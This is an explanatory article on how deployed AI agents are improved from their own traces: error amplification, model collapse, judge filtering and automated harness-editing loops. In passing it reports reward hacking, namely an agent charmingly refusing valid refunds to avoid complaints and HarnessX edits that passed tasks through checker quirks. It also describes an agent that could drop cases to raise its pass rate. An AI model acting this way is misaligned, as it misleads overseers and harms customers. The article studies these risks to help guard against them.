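# Self-improvement loops for deployed AI agents: how past errors enter training data and how they are kept out

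## How a deployed agent is improved from its own record

An AI agent is a language model, together with its surrounding software, that carries out multi-step tasks by calling tools such as an order database or a payment system. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and search internal files. Each run leaves a trace, which is a stored record of its inputs, actions, tool results, replies and outcome. Increasingly, engineers or other models look through these traces for mistakes and then rewrite the agent's instructions, add to its memory, change its software or retrain the model. This cycle is usually called a data flywheel, because using the agent produces the data that improves it.

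The same cycle can make an agent worse. A trace records what the agent did, which may not be what it should have done. If a mistake enters the training data as a good example, the next version learns it, repeats it and leaves more traces containing it, a process called error amplification. A related problem is model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on model output lose rare cases and eventually quality.

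### One refund, from complaint to release

A hypothetical online shop allows refunds within 30 days of delivery. A customer orders a lamp on 1 March, receives it on 12 March and reports on 5 April that it does not work. The shop owes a refund because 24 days have passed since delivery. The shop's agent looks up the order, counts 35 days from the order date instead and politely refuses. The customer writes "ok, thanks anyway" and leaves.

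The system stores a record of the run. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) describes NVIDIA's assistant NVInfo, which keeps the response, the reasoning behind it, and any thumbs up or down with the user's reasons. The lamp customer clicks neither, so the shop's trace has no rating.

A support worker then labels the trace as a wrongful refusal and notes the reason. An engineer uses the note to change the agent, perhaps by adding a line to its instructions. The changed agent then has to pass a gate, which is a test or approval required before it can serve customers. Here the gate might be a few hundred old refund cases, including the lamp case. If the new version passes, it replaces the old one, and its conversations become the next batch of traces.

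OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* (2026) shows developers a small version of the loop, using an agent that answers questions about a fictional company up for sale. Human and model comments on five of the agent's runs become reusable tests, an optimisation tool ranks possible changes, and the coding agent Codex implements them. A full pass through the loop takes about 20 minutes. A developer can approve each change or let the pipeline merge and deploy changes automatically.

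### Why operators want the loop

Tests written before release cover only the situations their writers thought of. The shop's date error appears only when a parcel travels slowly, so a test suite full of next-day deliveries would never catch it. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Keeta, the food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan, where a smaller in-house model was replacing a bought-in one. Training on old traces left errors concentrated in rare situations, and these surfaced only after release, when the new model had to handle conversations shaped by its own earlier replies.

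Keeta also revises its procedures, its tools change format, and its engineers patch prompts in a hurry, so behaviour that was correct under one configuration can be wrong under the next. If the lamp shop cuts its refund window to 14 days, every refund it rightly paid on day 20 becomes a misleading example. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025), a paper on customer support, gives the same reason for wanting a flywheel. Keeta also wanted one because the bought-in model will produce no more traces once it is retired, and its replacement will have only its own experience to learn from.

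### Prompt, memory, harness, weights

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model's weights (its learned numerical parameters) plus a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Many authors call the whole scaffold the harness, but the term can also mean only the tools, control flow, stored skills, retry rules and checks, with prompt and memory treated as separate levels. The refund error could be repaired at any of four levels: the weights, the prompt, the memory or the harness in this narrower sense.

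The prompt is the text that the model reads at the start of every conversation. The repair is to add one sentence telling the model to count the 30 days from delivery. This takes minutes, costs almost nothing and is easy to undo. The change reaches every customer at once, so a careless sentence, such as "if the date is unclear, refund", does damage just as quickly.

Such notes can also help less than they appear to. In *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights* (Mitra and Saluja, 2026), a larger model wrote notes for a small retail agent based on that agent's mistakes. The notes raised the agent's accuracy on isolated decisions from 70.3% to 80.9%. But when the larger model wrote notes by the same procedure without seeing the mistakes, accuracy still rose to 76.8%, so seeing them added only about 4 points. In full customer conversations, the notes brought no demonstrated gain.

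Memory is a store of past cases or lessons, and the software fetches a few that resemble the current conversation. The shop could file the lamp case there with a note that the window runs from delivery. The agent can also write such an entry at the end of a run, without an engineer. The entry helps only when the software retrieves it, so a customer who describes a late parcel in unusual words may still get the old refusal. For the same reason, a wrong entry can go unnoticed.

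The harness-level repair moves the arithmetic from the model to the order tool, which computes the days since delivery and returns "eligible". This takes programming and testing, but the tool then does the calculation the same way every time, even if its code has a bug.

To change the weights, the shop would collect many refund conversations, correct them, and train the model on them until it counts from delivery without a reminder. Ren and colleagues describe changes outside the weights as typically faster and easier to reverse, while training is slow and expensive and alters the model's behaviour globally. Training on refunds might also shift how the agent handles warranty claims. Nobody can find the refund rule in the weights and delete it, so the operator would have to restore the old weights to undo the change.

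*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) compares a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged with conventional training on competition mathematics. The first method took about $18 and six hours, while conventional training took roughly $10,000 and 20,000 GPU hours. The comparison somewhat favors the first method because that method started from a different and much larger model.

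Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, that an operator can roll back a bad weight update, but a corrupted skill in a shared library spreads to whatever uses it.

A loop can change an agent's harness or its weights, and in *SIA* (2026) a feedback agent chooses between the two. Commercial practice has been simpler. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed practitioners behind 86 systems in production or pilot use. Seventy per cent used off-the-shelf models without tuning the weights, and 79% built their prompts by hand. They said they relied on prompting because it needs fewer examples and carries over better to a new model. The data are from April to November 2025, so these shares may well have changed since.

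### What training does

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate fixed example texts. A reviewer rewrites the lamp refusal as a correct approval, and training makes each word of the rewritten reply more probable. SFT is efficient because the model learns from every word, but the examples often come from somebody else's conversations. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, an explainer from an AI company, compares this to watching a chess grandmaster play excellent moves in positions that a novice rarely reaches. An agent that misreads the order in its first step is soon in a conversation that no example covers, and one error leads to another.

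Reinforcement learning (RL) lets the model make its own attempts and trains it towards those that earn a higher score, called the reward. The reward arrives only once per attempt, so a score of zero doesn't show whether a refund agent failed at the lookup, the date or the reply. RL can also lead to reward hacking, in which the model earns the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. For example, if the shop rewards conversations that end without a complaint, the agent can earn the reward by refusing a refund charmingly enough that the customer doesn't complain.

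Training is on-policy when it uses outputs of the current model rather than an older or different one, as in RL on the model's own attempts. SFT on someone else's examples is off-policy. The two approaches can be combined by having a stronger teacher model grade every word of the student model's own attempt. Thinking Machines cite results from the Qwen team, in which this method scored 74.4% on a mathematics test after 1,800 GPU hours, while RL scored 67.6% after 17,920.

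In a flywheel, archived traces are on-policy only for the agent version that produced them, and they become a little more off-policy with each new release.

### A judge's opinion and independent evidence

People cannot label every trace, so operators often use a judge, a model that scores or labels an agent's output. In the lamp conversation, the agent's reply is courteous and cites the 30-day rule. If the judge is the same model as the agent, it may also count the 30 days from the order date and approve the reply.

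When the generator and evaluator share weights, their errors coincide, and training can reinforce the mistakes the model is most confident about. Chen and colleagues call this the self-confirming loop. Developers can easily adopt this set-up without meaning to, because OpenAI's cookbook by default uses one model, GPT-5.5, as agent, critic, test writer, judge and optimiser. Unless they swap in other models, the human comments are the main source of information from outside GPT-5.5.

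Independent evidence is information about correctness that does not come from the model being improved. Keeta's test simulator supplies some of it by checking the business records for an executed refund after a simulated conversation, so an agent that announces a refund without issuing one fails. In the lamp case, the shop's records show that no money moved, as the agent stated, but they don't show whether the shop owed the money. A person or a program has to apply the policy to the delivery date to determine that.

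Chen and colleagues rank formal proof checkers highest among the available signals, followed by execution feedback such as software tests, then learned judges, and finally a model's own confidence. Across the literature, they find that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger with higher-ranked signals, a pattern they describe as qualitative rather than measured. Customer service agents can't use the highest-ranked signal because, as Jiang and colleagues note, no verifier can certify a whole conversation as correct.

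### Where errors get in

Errors enter the training data most directly when a bad output passes for a good one. The lamp conversation was short and polite, and it closed without a complaint. A filter that selects conversations "resolved without escalation" will include it, and SFT will then train the agent to imitate the refusal.

If a benchmark's labels are wrong, a self-improvement loop that relies on it can optimise the agent partly against correct answers. Mitra and Saluja commissioned a blind audit of a public tool-use benchmark, which found that 146 of 240 test items were clearly defective, almost always because the scoring marked a correct response as wrong. Agents with learned notes did about as well as the plain agent on the full test but scored about 6 points lower on the clean items, though that gap could be due to chance.

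A failure can also come from something other than the model. Suppose the agent had counted correctly, but the order database had put the order date in the delivery field. The customer would get the same refusal. Training the model to approve such cases would teach it to disregard the field, even after the database was fixed. Jiang and colleagues list the written procedures, the tools, the harness, the simulator, the judge and the infrastructure as other possible sources of failure, and their system attributes each failure to a component before it trains anything. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of the field, treat finding the right component to change and obtaining valid feedback as the two central difficulties.

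The hardest errors to notice are those that leave no data. The shop can inspect a returned lamp after paying a refund, but if it refuses the refund, it never finds out whether the claim was sound. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) show how severe it can be, using a toy example of a lender. Every applicant would repay, but the lender's model rejects a group that makes up nine tenths of them. The best available model, fitted to all applicants, would treat both groups alike. But the lender sees repayments only from the accepted tenth, and a single round of retraining on those pushes its model to the most extreme version of its existing rule, which is as far from the right answer as is mathematically possible.

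*Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) states that a case's share of the training data is proportional to how often it occurs multiplied by the probability that the system lets it through. When that probability is zero, the case never enters the training data, so nothing corrects the low score that excluded it. Keeping the probability above zero prevents this. For example, a shop could pay a random one in fifty of the refunds its agent would otherwise refuse, inspect the returns, and count each of those cases fifty times when estimating the agent's error rate. The shop would have to accept paying some bad claims.

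### What counts as self-improvement

Authors apply the word "self-improving" to almost all of this. OpenAI describes *Self-Evolving Agents* as a guide to "autonomous agent retraining", but the loop it teaches rewrites prompts. Chen and colleagues, who found that 74% of the 1,250 papers they collected were posted in 2026, complain that the terms "self-refine", "self-reward", "self-play" and "self-evolve" blur together very different aims.

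The surveys differ on what counts as self-improvement. Ren and colleagues require a lasting change to the agent, which excludes a model that only revises its own draft. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, also require some self-initiated learning, but they include early forms and describe full autonomy as an aspiration. By either definition, an engineer who adds a line about delivery dates is doing ordinary maintenance.

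Chen and colleagues draw a more useful distinction between bounded self-improvement, in which a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator, and open-ended self-improvement, in which it also modifies the criteria or the improvement process itself. The lamp shop's loop is bounded as long as people outside it set the refund policy and choose the test cases. It would stop being bounded if the agent could drop the slow-parcel cases because they lowered its pass rate. Nearly all the work in the survey is bounded, and Jiang and colleagues also classify Keeta's system as bounded, with a person approving each release. *Do Self-Improving Vision-Language Agents Really Learn to See?* (2026) describes the common pattern, in which prompts, skills or memories change from round to round while the procedure that revises them stays the same.

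Fixed criteria make a loop easier to check, but they do not guarantee that the loop improves the agent. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows in a formal model that accepted updates can raise the measured score in every round while the true score falls. If the shop's test cases are all next-day deliveries, each new release of its agent can apply the 30-day rule faster and more consistently and pass every gate, yet turn away more customers whose lamps arrived late.

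## Training repeatedly on a model's own output

Researchers first studied how errors pass from one model to the next in a simpler setting than the lamp shop's, with no customers, gates or corrections. One model generates text, a second trains on it and generates more, and a third trains on the second's output.

### Nine generations of Wikipedia text

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, ran the best-known experiments of this kind. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model write the 64 tokens that follow each one. These continuations formed an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on this dataset, used that model to produce another, and continued in this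 way up to the ninth generation. They ran the whole sequence five times.

The damage was measured with perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between when it predicts real text. Fine-tuning on the real articles had lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. Training on generated text raised it by 20 to 28 points. In a second version of the experiment, each new training set also included a random tenth of the original data, and the models got only slightly worse.

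Rare material disappeared first. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of the original distribution's tails early collapse. In late collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original distribution and usually varies much less. The Wikipedia models drifted towards text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability. They also began to produce some sequences that the first model would never have produced, because each generation had learned the errors of the one before. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

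The output was full of repeated phrases, so the team tested whether repetition was the cause. Penalising it made the models worse, doubling their perplexity. Beam search, which the models used to generate text, probably did contribute, because it looks for the most probable continuation and so leaves out unusual ones from the start. The team also didn't filter the text before training the next model on it.

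### Why the spread shrinks

Shumailov and colleagues identify three sources of error: a finite sample, a model too simple for the data, and an imperfect training procedure. A small example shows that a finite sample alone is enough to cause collapse.

Suppose that delivery times follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². A statistician draws n delivery times, fits a normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, discards them, draws n new values from the fitted distribution, and repeats. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the sample from its own mean, x̄. The sum of those squared distances can be rewritten as

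Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² = Σ(xᵢ − μ)² − n(x̄ − μ)².

The first term on the right has an expected value of nσ². The second has an expected value of σ², because the mean of n draws has variance σ²/n. The expected sum is therefore (n − 1)σ², and dividing by n gives an expected variance estimate of (1 − 1/n)σ². Each round multiplies the expected variance by the same factor, so after k rounds it is (1 − 1/n)^k times the original. With n = 100, the expected variance after 100 rounds is about 37% of the original.

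Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but the distribution still collapses. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and equal percentage rises and falls don't cancel out. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance. With n = 100, a typical run keeps a little over a third of its variance after 100 rounds, while the average across runs stays at 100% because the variance grows in a few of them. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance goes to zero with probability one in this unbiased case.

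*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) calculates how many rounds of training it takes for a model to collapse. For a normal distribution, the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. For words, survival depends on how often the word occurred in the original text, and common words last for many rounds. A word that occurred once has about a 63% chance of appearing in the first generated dataset. By the paper's formula, it has about a 16% chance of surviving ten rounds, compared with about 82% for a word that occurred ten times.

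### Replacing the data or adding to it

In these examples, each new dataset replaces the previous one. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that data more often accumulates, since people who publish generated text don't delete what was there before. They compared replacing data with accumulating it in linear regression, which can be solved exactly. The inputs stay the same, each fitted model generates new answers with some random noise, and the next model learns from those answers.

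If new answers replace old ones, each round's noise adds fully to the error, which grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If new answers are added to the old ones, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives, so its noise moves the fitted model 1/i as far and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The total squared error from noise is then proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The paper also considers an intermediate case, in which the training set grows every round but contains only the latest model's output.

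| Models fitted so far | New data replaces old | Only new data, but more each round | New data joins the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | about 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | about 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | infinite | infinite | 1.64 |

*Expected error as a multiple of the first model's error.*

The middle column shows that a larger dataset does not fully explain the benefit of accumulation. Steady growth only slows the buildup of error. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), which treats repeated training as a random walk, finds that faster growth can prevent collapse. But an operator would then need ever larger batches, and keeping the original data takes far fewer resources.

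Gerstgrasser and colleagues then trained small language models from scratch on simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the stories, so even the original data was synthetic. Replacing the stories each round raised the error on held-out text for every model size they tried, while accumulating them kept the error level or lowered it. When the team trained image models on accumulated pictures of faces, the error still rose, though far more slowly than with replacement. The generated pictures kept broad features such as gender but seemed to lose glasses and accessories.

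Whether the face model collapsed depends on the definition. *Position* (2025) argues that the popular account of model collapse exaggerates the threat, and counts eight definitions in the literature, some of which conflict. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists them, including error that grows without bound, shrinking variance, and the loss of particular groups of cases. If collapse means unbounded error, accumulation can prevent it. The loss of particular groups of cases would matter more to a shop whose agent has forgotten how to handle late parcels.

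Later work largely supports the benefit of keeping real data. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues also found that accumulation keeps error bounded (*Collapse or Thrive?*, 2024). Fu et al. proved that a constant proportion of real data is enough for convergence in transformers that learn from examples in their input (*A Theoretical Perspective*, 2025). But nobody knows how much real data a practical system needs. Chen and colleagues conclude that fully closed loops degrade, that no practical system has to run one, and that no one has established how little outside information is enough.

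### Which regime a deployed agent is in

A deployed agent doesn't fit either regime exactly. Customers write new questions, couriers deliver new parcels and the payment system records new refunds, so much of each trace is new information about the world. The agent generates only its own decisions and replies, but these are what SFT teaches the next version to imitate. The lamp shop's traces will therefore continue to include late parcels, but they may no longer show the right way to handle them.

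If the shop retrains every month on only the previous month's traces, new replies replace old ones. If it keeps every trace, replies accumulate, but each change to the refund policy or the tools makes some old traces wrong. This gives operators a reason to replace old traces even when storage is cheap. They can avoid the worst effects of replacement by including a set of human-checked conversations in every training set and rechecking those conversations when the policy changes.

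A model can train on another model's replies without creating a loop. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. In its theory, a model collapses if a chain of training data connects it to an unstable source, meaning a model that receives nothing from stable data. A model that learns only from stable sources does not collapse, even if all its training data is synthetic. An agent that imitates one fixed teacher inherits the teacher's mistakes, but those mistakes don't compound from round to round unless the agent's own output also enters the training data.

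Random sampling loses little variety at the scale of a busy support desk. With 10,000 samples a month, a year of monthly retraining would reduce the normal distribution's expected variance by about 0.1%. The main risk from random sampling is to behaviour that appears in only a handful of traces. Common behaviour changes much faster when a filter consistently selects some replies over others.

### What a verifier adds

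*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies loops in which a verifier, either a person or a better model, accepts or rejects each generated example before training. In the paper's regression model, the verifier has its own estimate of the right answer and rejects examples too far from it. This reduces random error but also pulls the trained model towards the verifier's estimate, including any bias in it. A single round helps if the reduction in random error outweighs the added bias.

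Over many rounds, the influence of the original data fades and the model converges on the verifier's estimate. If that estimate is correct, the model keeps improving. A slightly biased verifier produces early gains that later stall or reverse, and a badly biased one makes the model worse than it was at the start. Making the verifier stricter speeds up convergence but doesn't change where the model ends up, so it doesn't correct for the verifier's bias.

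The team tested this on handwritten digits by training an image generator on only 500 real images, then retraining it for 40 rounds on its own output. A verifier kept the most realistic 10% of the images of each digit. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, the best generator reached 21.17, compared with 17.56 for one trained on all 60,000 real images. Without a verifier, the images degraded badly. The best verifier was trained on those 60,000 images, so the generator was learning from them indirectly. With weaker verifiers, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

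Filtering can also cause some of the loss it is supposed to prevent. Yi and colleagues selected images separately for each digit so that easy digits would not crowd out the rest, but the verifier still disproportionately rejected the kinds of image that were hard for the generator to produce. A support agent's filter could likewise disproportionately reject long conversations about unusual refunds, because they look messier than routine ones even when the agent handles them correctly.

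In a third experiment, a small language model wrote news summaries for 15 rounds and retrained on the best eighth of them. The summaries improved and then levelled off with this filter, but stayed near their starting quality without it. The filter scored each summary against one from the original dataset, whereas the lamp shop has no such reference answer for each new conversation. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) studies what verification can achieve when no further real answers are available, and cites earlier findings that errors from one generation can persist through later ones.

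### When filtering corrects and when it amplifies

A simple formula describes what a filter does to a particular error. Admission is the decision to let a trace into the training data, and an admission rate is the share of traces of a given kind that get in. Suppose a fraction c of the agent's outputs are correct and a fraction e contain a certain error, and the filter admits them at rates a and b. The training data then contains correct outputs and errors in the proportion ca to eb. If the next model reproduces that mix, the odds of the error against a correct output change as follows:

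new odds = old odds × (b ÷ a).

Suppose a filter admits correct outputs at rate a and outputs with a particular error at rate b. After k rounds, the filter has multiplied the odds of the error by (b ÷ a)^k, so the error becomes rarer if b is less than a and more common if b is greater. The filter's overall accuracy doesn't appear in the formula.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of an agent's outputs are correct, 9% contain ordinary errors and 1% contain errors the judge shares. The judge admits 90% of the correct outputs, 45% of the ordinary errors and 95% of the shared ones. Each round halves the odds of an ordinary error and multiplies the odds of a shared error by 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.056.

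| Round | Ordinary errors | Shared errors | All errors | Outputs the judge approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% | 86.0% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 1.1% | 5.8% | 87.9% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 90.1% |
| 20 | almost 0 | 3.2% | 3.2% | 90.2% |
| 43 | almost 0 | 10.2% | 10.2% | 90.5% |

Total error starts at 10% and is lowest after six rounds. After ten rounds it is about 1.9%, which is a success by most standards, but shared errors have almost doubled and now make up nearly all of the remaining errors. After 43 rounds, total error is back above 10%. The judge's approval rate rises throughout, so an operator who watches only that rate won't see that total error has started rising again.

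In this example, a modest amount of independent evidence is enough to reverse the growth in shared errors. They stop growing once their admission rate falls from 95% to 90%, which means removing one in nineteen of those the judge admits. Checking a random 6% of the admitted traces by hand and removing every wrong one would barely be enough. Checking half of them would nearly halve the odds of a shared error each round.

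Keeping old data can also help by limiting shared errors, though it doesn't correct them. If a tenth of every training set comes from the original, unfiltered mix, shared errors level off at about 2.3% instead of growing indefinitely. But ordinary errors never fall below about 1.6%, because the original data keeps reintroducing them, so the old data is worth cleaning before reuse.

### Errors that model and judge share

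A judge that makes the same mistake as an agent can score the error above a correct reply. If it shares the lamp agent's date error, it will also mark down an agent that pays the refund, because it will calculate that the customer was too late.

Using a different model as the judge has limited benefit because different models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, so that good models wouldn't look similar just because both are usually right. Models from the same developer or with the same base architecture agreed more often in their errors. More accurate models did too, so upgrading the agent and the judge together may leave them with more mistakes in common.

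A different kind of judge may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another type of automated grader. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when given instructions meant to prevent a known weakness. The causes are unclear. The judges may read instructions too literally or share assumptions from their training. Some of the "errors" may also have been correct judgments, since human raters sometimes disagreed.

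Requiring approval from two like-minded judges can make shared errors accumulate faster. Suppose a second judge has the same admission rates as the first, and their verdicts are otherwise independent. Both would approve about 90% of shared errors but only 81% of correct outputs. Each round would then multiply the ratio of shared errors to correct outputs by 1.114 instead of 1.056, and after ten rounds shared errors would reach 3.2% instead of 1.9%. Ordinary errors would disappear faster, so the loop would look better in its early rounds.

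Using the model's own confidence as the filter is riskier still. *ForTIFAI* (2025) found that a fine-tuned one-billion-parameter Llama model gave markedly higher probabilities to text it had generated than to unseen text. The base model showed no such difference. A filter that keeps text to which the fine-tuned model gives high probability will therefore tend to keep text that repeats the model's own patterns.

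Even without retraining, a model that only reviews itself soon runs out of things to change. Chen and colleagues describe the Mirror Loop study, in which models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, but rose again after a single verification step in the third round.

### How real training departs from the formula

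The formula assumes that each model reproduces its training mix exactly, but deployed agents often favour their most probable reply, which makes common replies even more common. This can remove the remaining errors without any filter when the agent handles a situation correctly nine times in ten, but it can also remove the few correct replies if the agent gets late parcels wrong nine times in ten. An agent with an average error rate of 1% can still be wrong nearly every time in a rare situation.

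Models also generalise, so a few corrected conversations might teach the agent to count from delivery in every case, which would reduce the error much faster than the formula predicts. The agent might also learn from a few wrong conversations to use the order date for warranties and exchanges too, even though no trace in the training data contains that mistake.

Admission rates won't stay fixed, either. As the agent learns which replies the judge accepts, it may produce new kinds of error that the judge accepts, adding to the errors that started as 1% of outputs. This pressure is stronger in RL than in SFT. An operator can measure the rates for one round by having people label a sample of admitted and rejected traces, but has to repeat the measurement after each release.

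Clean data does not guarantee stable training either. Chen and colleagues cite experiments on code generation in which the reward came from testing whether the code was correct. The share of problems solved on the first attempt rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero. Standard limits on how much the model could change did not prevent the collapse. Training on a very small set of repair examples can also destabilise a model.

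Finally, a filter can only choose among the replies it receives. If the lamp shop's agent always counts from the order date, its traces contain no correct refund for a late parcel, and even a perfect judge can only reject the agent's replies in those cases. The first correct example has to come from somewhere else, such as a support worker who rewrites the refusal.

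## Agents that rewrite their prompts and software

An edit to the prompt or the surrounding software, such as the lamp shop's added line about delivery dates, can lead an agent to give correct replies that appear in none of its traces. In the loops described here, a model reads the traces and writes such edits, and an automatic test determines which to keep. Commercial use is still uncommon. Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* that only 9% of the systems in Pan and colleagues' survey used any automated design, even simple model-assisted prompt tuning.

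### Four stages and a fixed rule

*HarnessX* (2026), by the Darwin Agent Team, describes a loop that edits an agent's prompts, tools, memory and control code. In each round, the agent attempts every task in a fixed benchmark set twice, and a task counts as solved if either attempt succeeds. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, then works through four stages.

1. It summarises the traces. One round on 103 research questions from the GAIA benchmark produces about 10 million tokens, which it reduces to about 10,000. Each task gets an entry with its outcome, the kind of failure and the component that seems responsible.
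2. It plans, by listing what keeps failing, which edits earlier rounds tried and which kinds of edit are still untried.
3. It proposes one or more edits. Each comes with a manifest that names the changed components and predicts which tasks will improve and which might suffer.
4. It criticises the proposals, checks them against the traces, and either ranks them or rejects them all.

Ordinary code makes the final decision on each edit, and the model cannot overrule it. The code's main rule is that an edit must not make the agent fail a task it previously solved.

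A single edit can produce both a real repair and a reward hack, and the accuracy score counts both as gains. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept getting empty text when it opened Wikipedia pages. In round 10, the loop wrote a tool that fetched articles through Wikipedia's API and added an instruction telling the agent to try it first. Accuracy rose from 74.8% to 79.6%, the largest single gain of that run. However, the next round's traces showed that some of the newly solved tasks had passed because of quirks in how the checker read answers, without any real retrieval. The loop later added a guard against this.

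### What the gains measure

The loop improved 14 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 14.5 percentage points.

| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 83.6 → 94.8 | 76.9 → 97.8 | 53.0 → 97.0 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 60.0 → 76.0 | 55.0 → 73.0 | 36.0 → 49.0 |
| GAIA (research questions) | 73.8 → 83.5 | 73.8 → 73.8 | 20.3 → 37.4 |
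| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 76.4 → 87.3 | 45.5 → 63.6 | 23.6 → 41.8 |
| τ³-Bench (customer service) | 89.6 → 95.0 | 76.2 → 90.7 | 93.5 → 94.6 |

*Percentage of tasks solved in at least one of two attempts, at the start and at the best round.*

These scores are from the best round, which was often not the last. GPT-5.4 reached 63.6% on software bugs in round 3 but had fallen to 50.9% by round 5. On GAIA, it ended 15 rounds at 49.5%. It had lost about 25 of 103 tasks, although the rule it ran under forbids losing any.

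The loop was also tested on the same tasks it learned from. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) cites several studies in which gains measured this way shrank or vanished on new tasks. It therefore holds some tasks back for testing and draws each training batch from five benchmarks, so that an edit has to work on all five.

In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report somewhat more encouraging results on new tasks. They evolved sixteen agents, using four methods, two harnesses and two benchmarks, and ran each agent eight times on every task. Ten of the sixteen improved on tasks that the loop had never used. But all sixteen also lost tasks that the original agent had solved at least once. One banking agent's success rate rose by 5.2 points while it lost ten of 97 tasks. Even an unchanged agent would lose some tasks by chance,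 since a task solved once in eight attempts may well go unsolved in the next eight. Still, an operator who looks only at the average success rate would miss such losses.

### Six reminders

*HarnessX* reports a failure on the telecom part of τ³-Bench, where an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled support requests under a written policy. In rounds 2 to 6, the loop made five edits, each adding another reminder rule. The share of tasks solved rose from 89.5% to 100% in round 4, then fell to 94.7% by round 6 as later rules conflicted with earlier ones.

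In round 7 the critic stage flagged that all five previous edits were of one type, reminders. Although the score had already slipped, the critic approved a sixth because most of the predicted improvements had come true and the log recorded no regressions. The sixth reminder cut the score by 14.0 points, to 80.7%. By round 9 the loop had replaced all the reminders, and the score was back at 99.1%.

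The paper attributes the problem to the acceptance rule, which checks only whether a task is solved. An agent can become much less reliable at a task and still solve it in one of two attempts. The system also ignores changes of up to 5% in the number of tasks solved in a single round, to avoid reacting to noise.

This explains the slow slide better than the final drop. A 14-point fall means that tasks went from solved to unsolved, which the rule should block. The paper's appendix shows that the planning stage has instructions to look for regressions caused by the previous round's edit, so the loop apparently detects some losses only after an edit is in use.

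### How small losses add up

Suppose an agent's chance p of succeeding on each attempt at a task is 96%, and each new reminder lowers p by 6 percentage points (these numbers are invented). With two attempts, the agent's chance of solving the task at least once is 1 − (1 − p)².

| Reminders added | Success per attempt | Solved at least once in two | Change from previous version | Change from original |
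|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 99.8% | – | – |
| 1 | 90% | 99.0% | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 84% | 97.4% | −1.6 | −2.4 |
| 3 | 78% | 95.2% | −2.3 | −4.7 |
| 4 | 72% | 92.2% | −3.0 | −7.7 |
| 5 | 66% | 88.4% | −3.7 | −11.4 |
| 6 | 60% | 84.0% | −4.4 | −15.8 |

No single reminder lowers the score by 5 points, so a gate that compares each version with the previous one and allows losses of up to 5 points accepts all six. Measured against the original version, the loss exceeds that limit at the fourth reminder. Customers get only one attempt, so the failure rate they see has risen from 4% to 40%.

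Drug researchers call this kind of gradual decline bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated repeated approval of updates to medical software. Accuracy regularly drifted down under policies that did not limit their own error rate.

Whether an operator notices a decline depends on which old version they compare the new one with. In round 6, one round before the big drop, the telecom agent was still 5.2 points better than the version it had started from but already 5.3 points worse than in round 4. A comparison with only the original would have missed that loss. An operator therefore needs to keep the best earlier version as well as the first and run both on the same cases as the new one, though repeated testing on the same cases has statistical limits.

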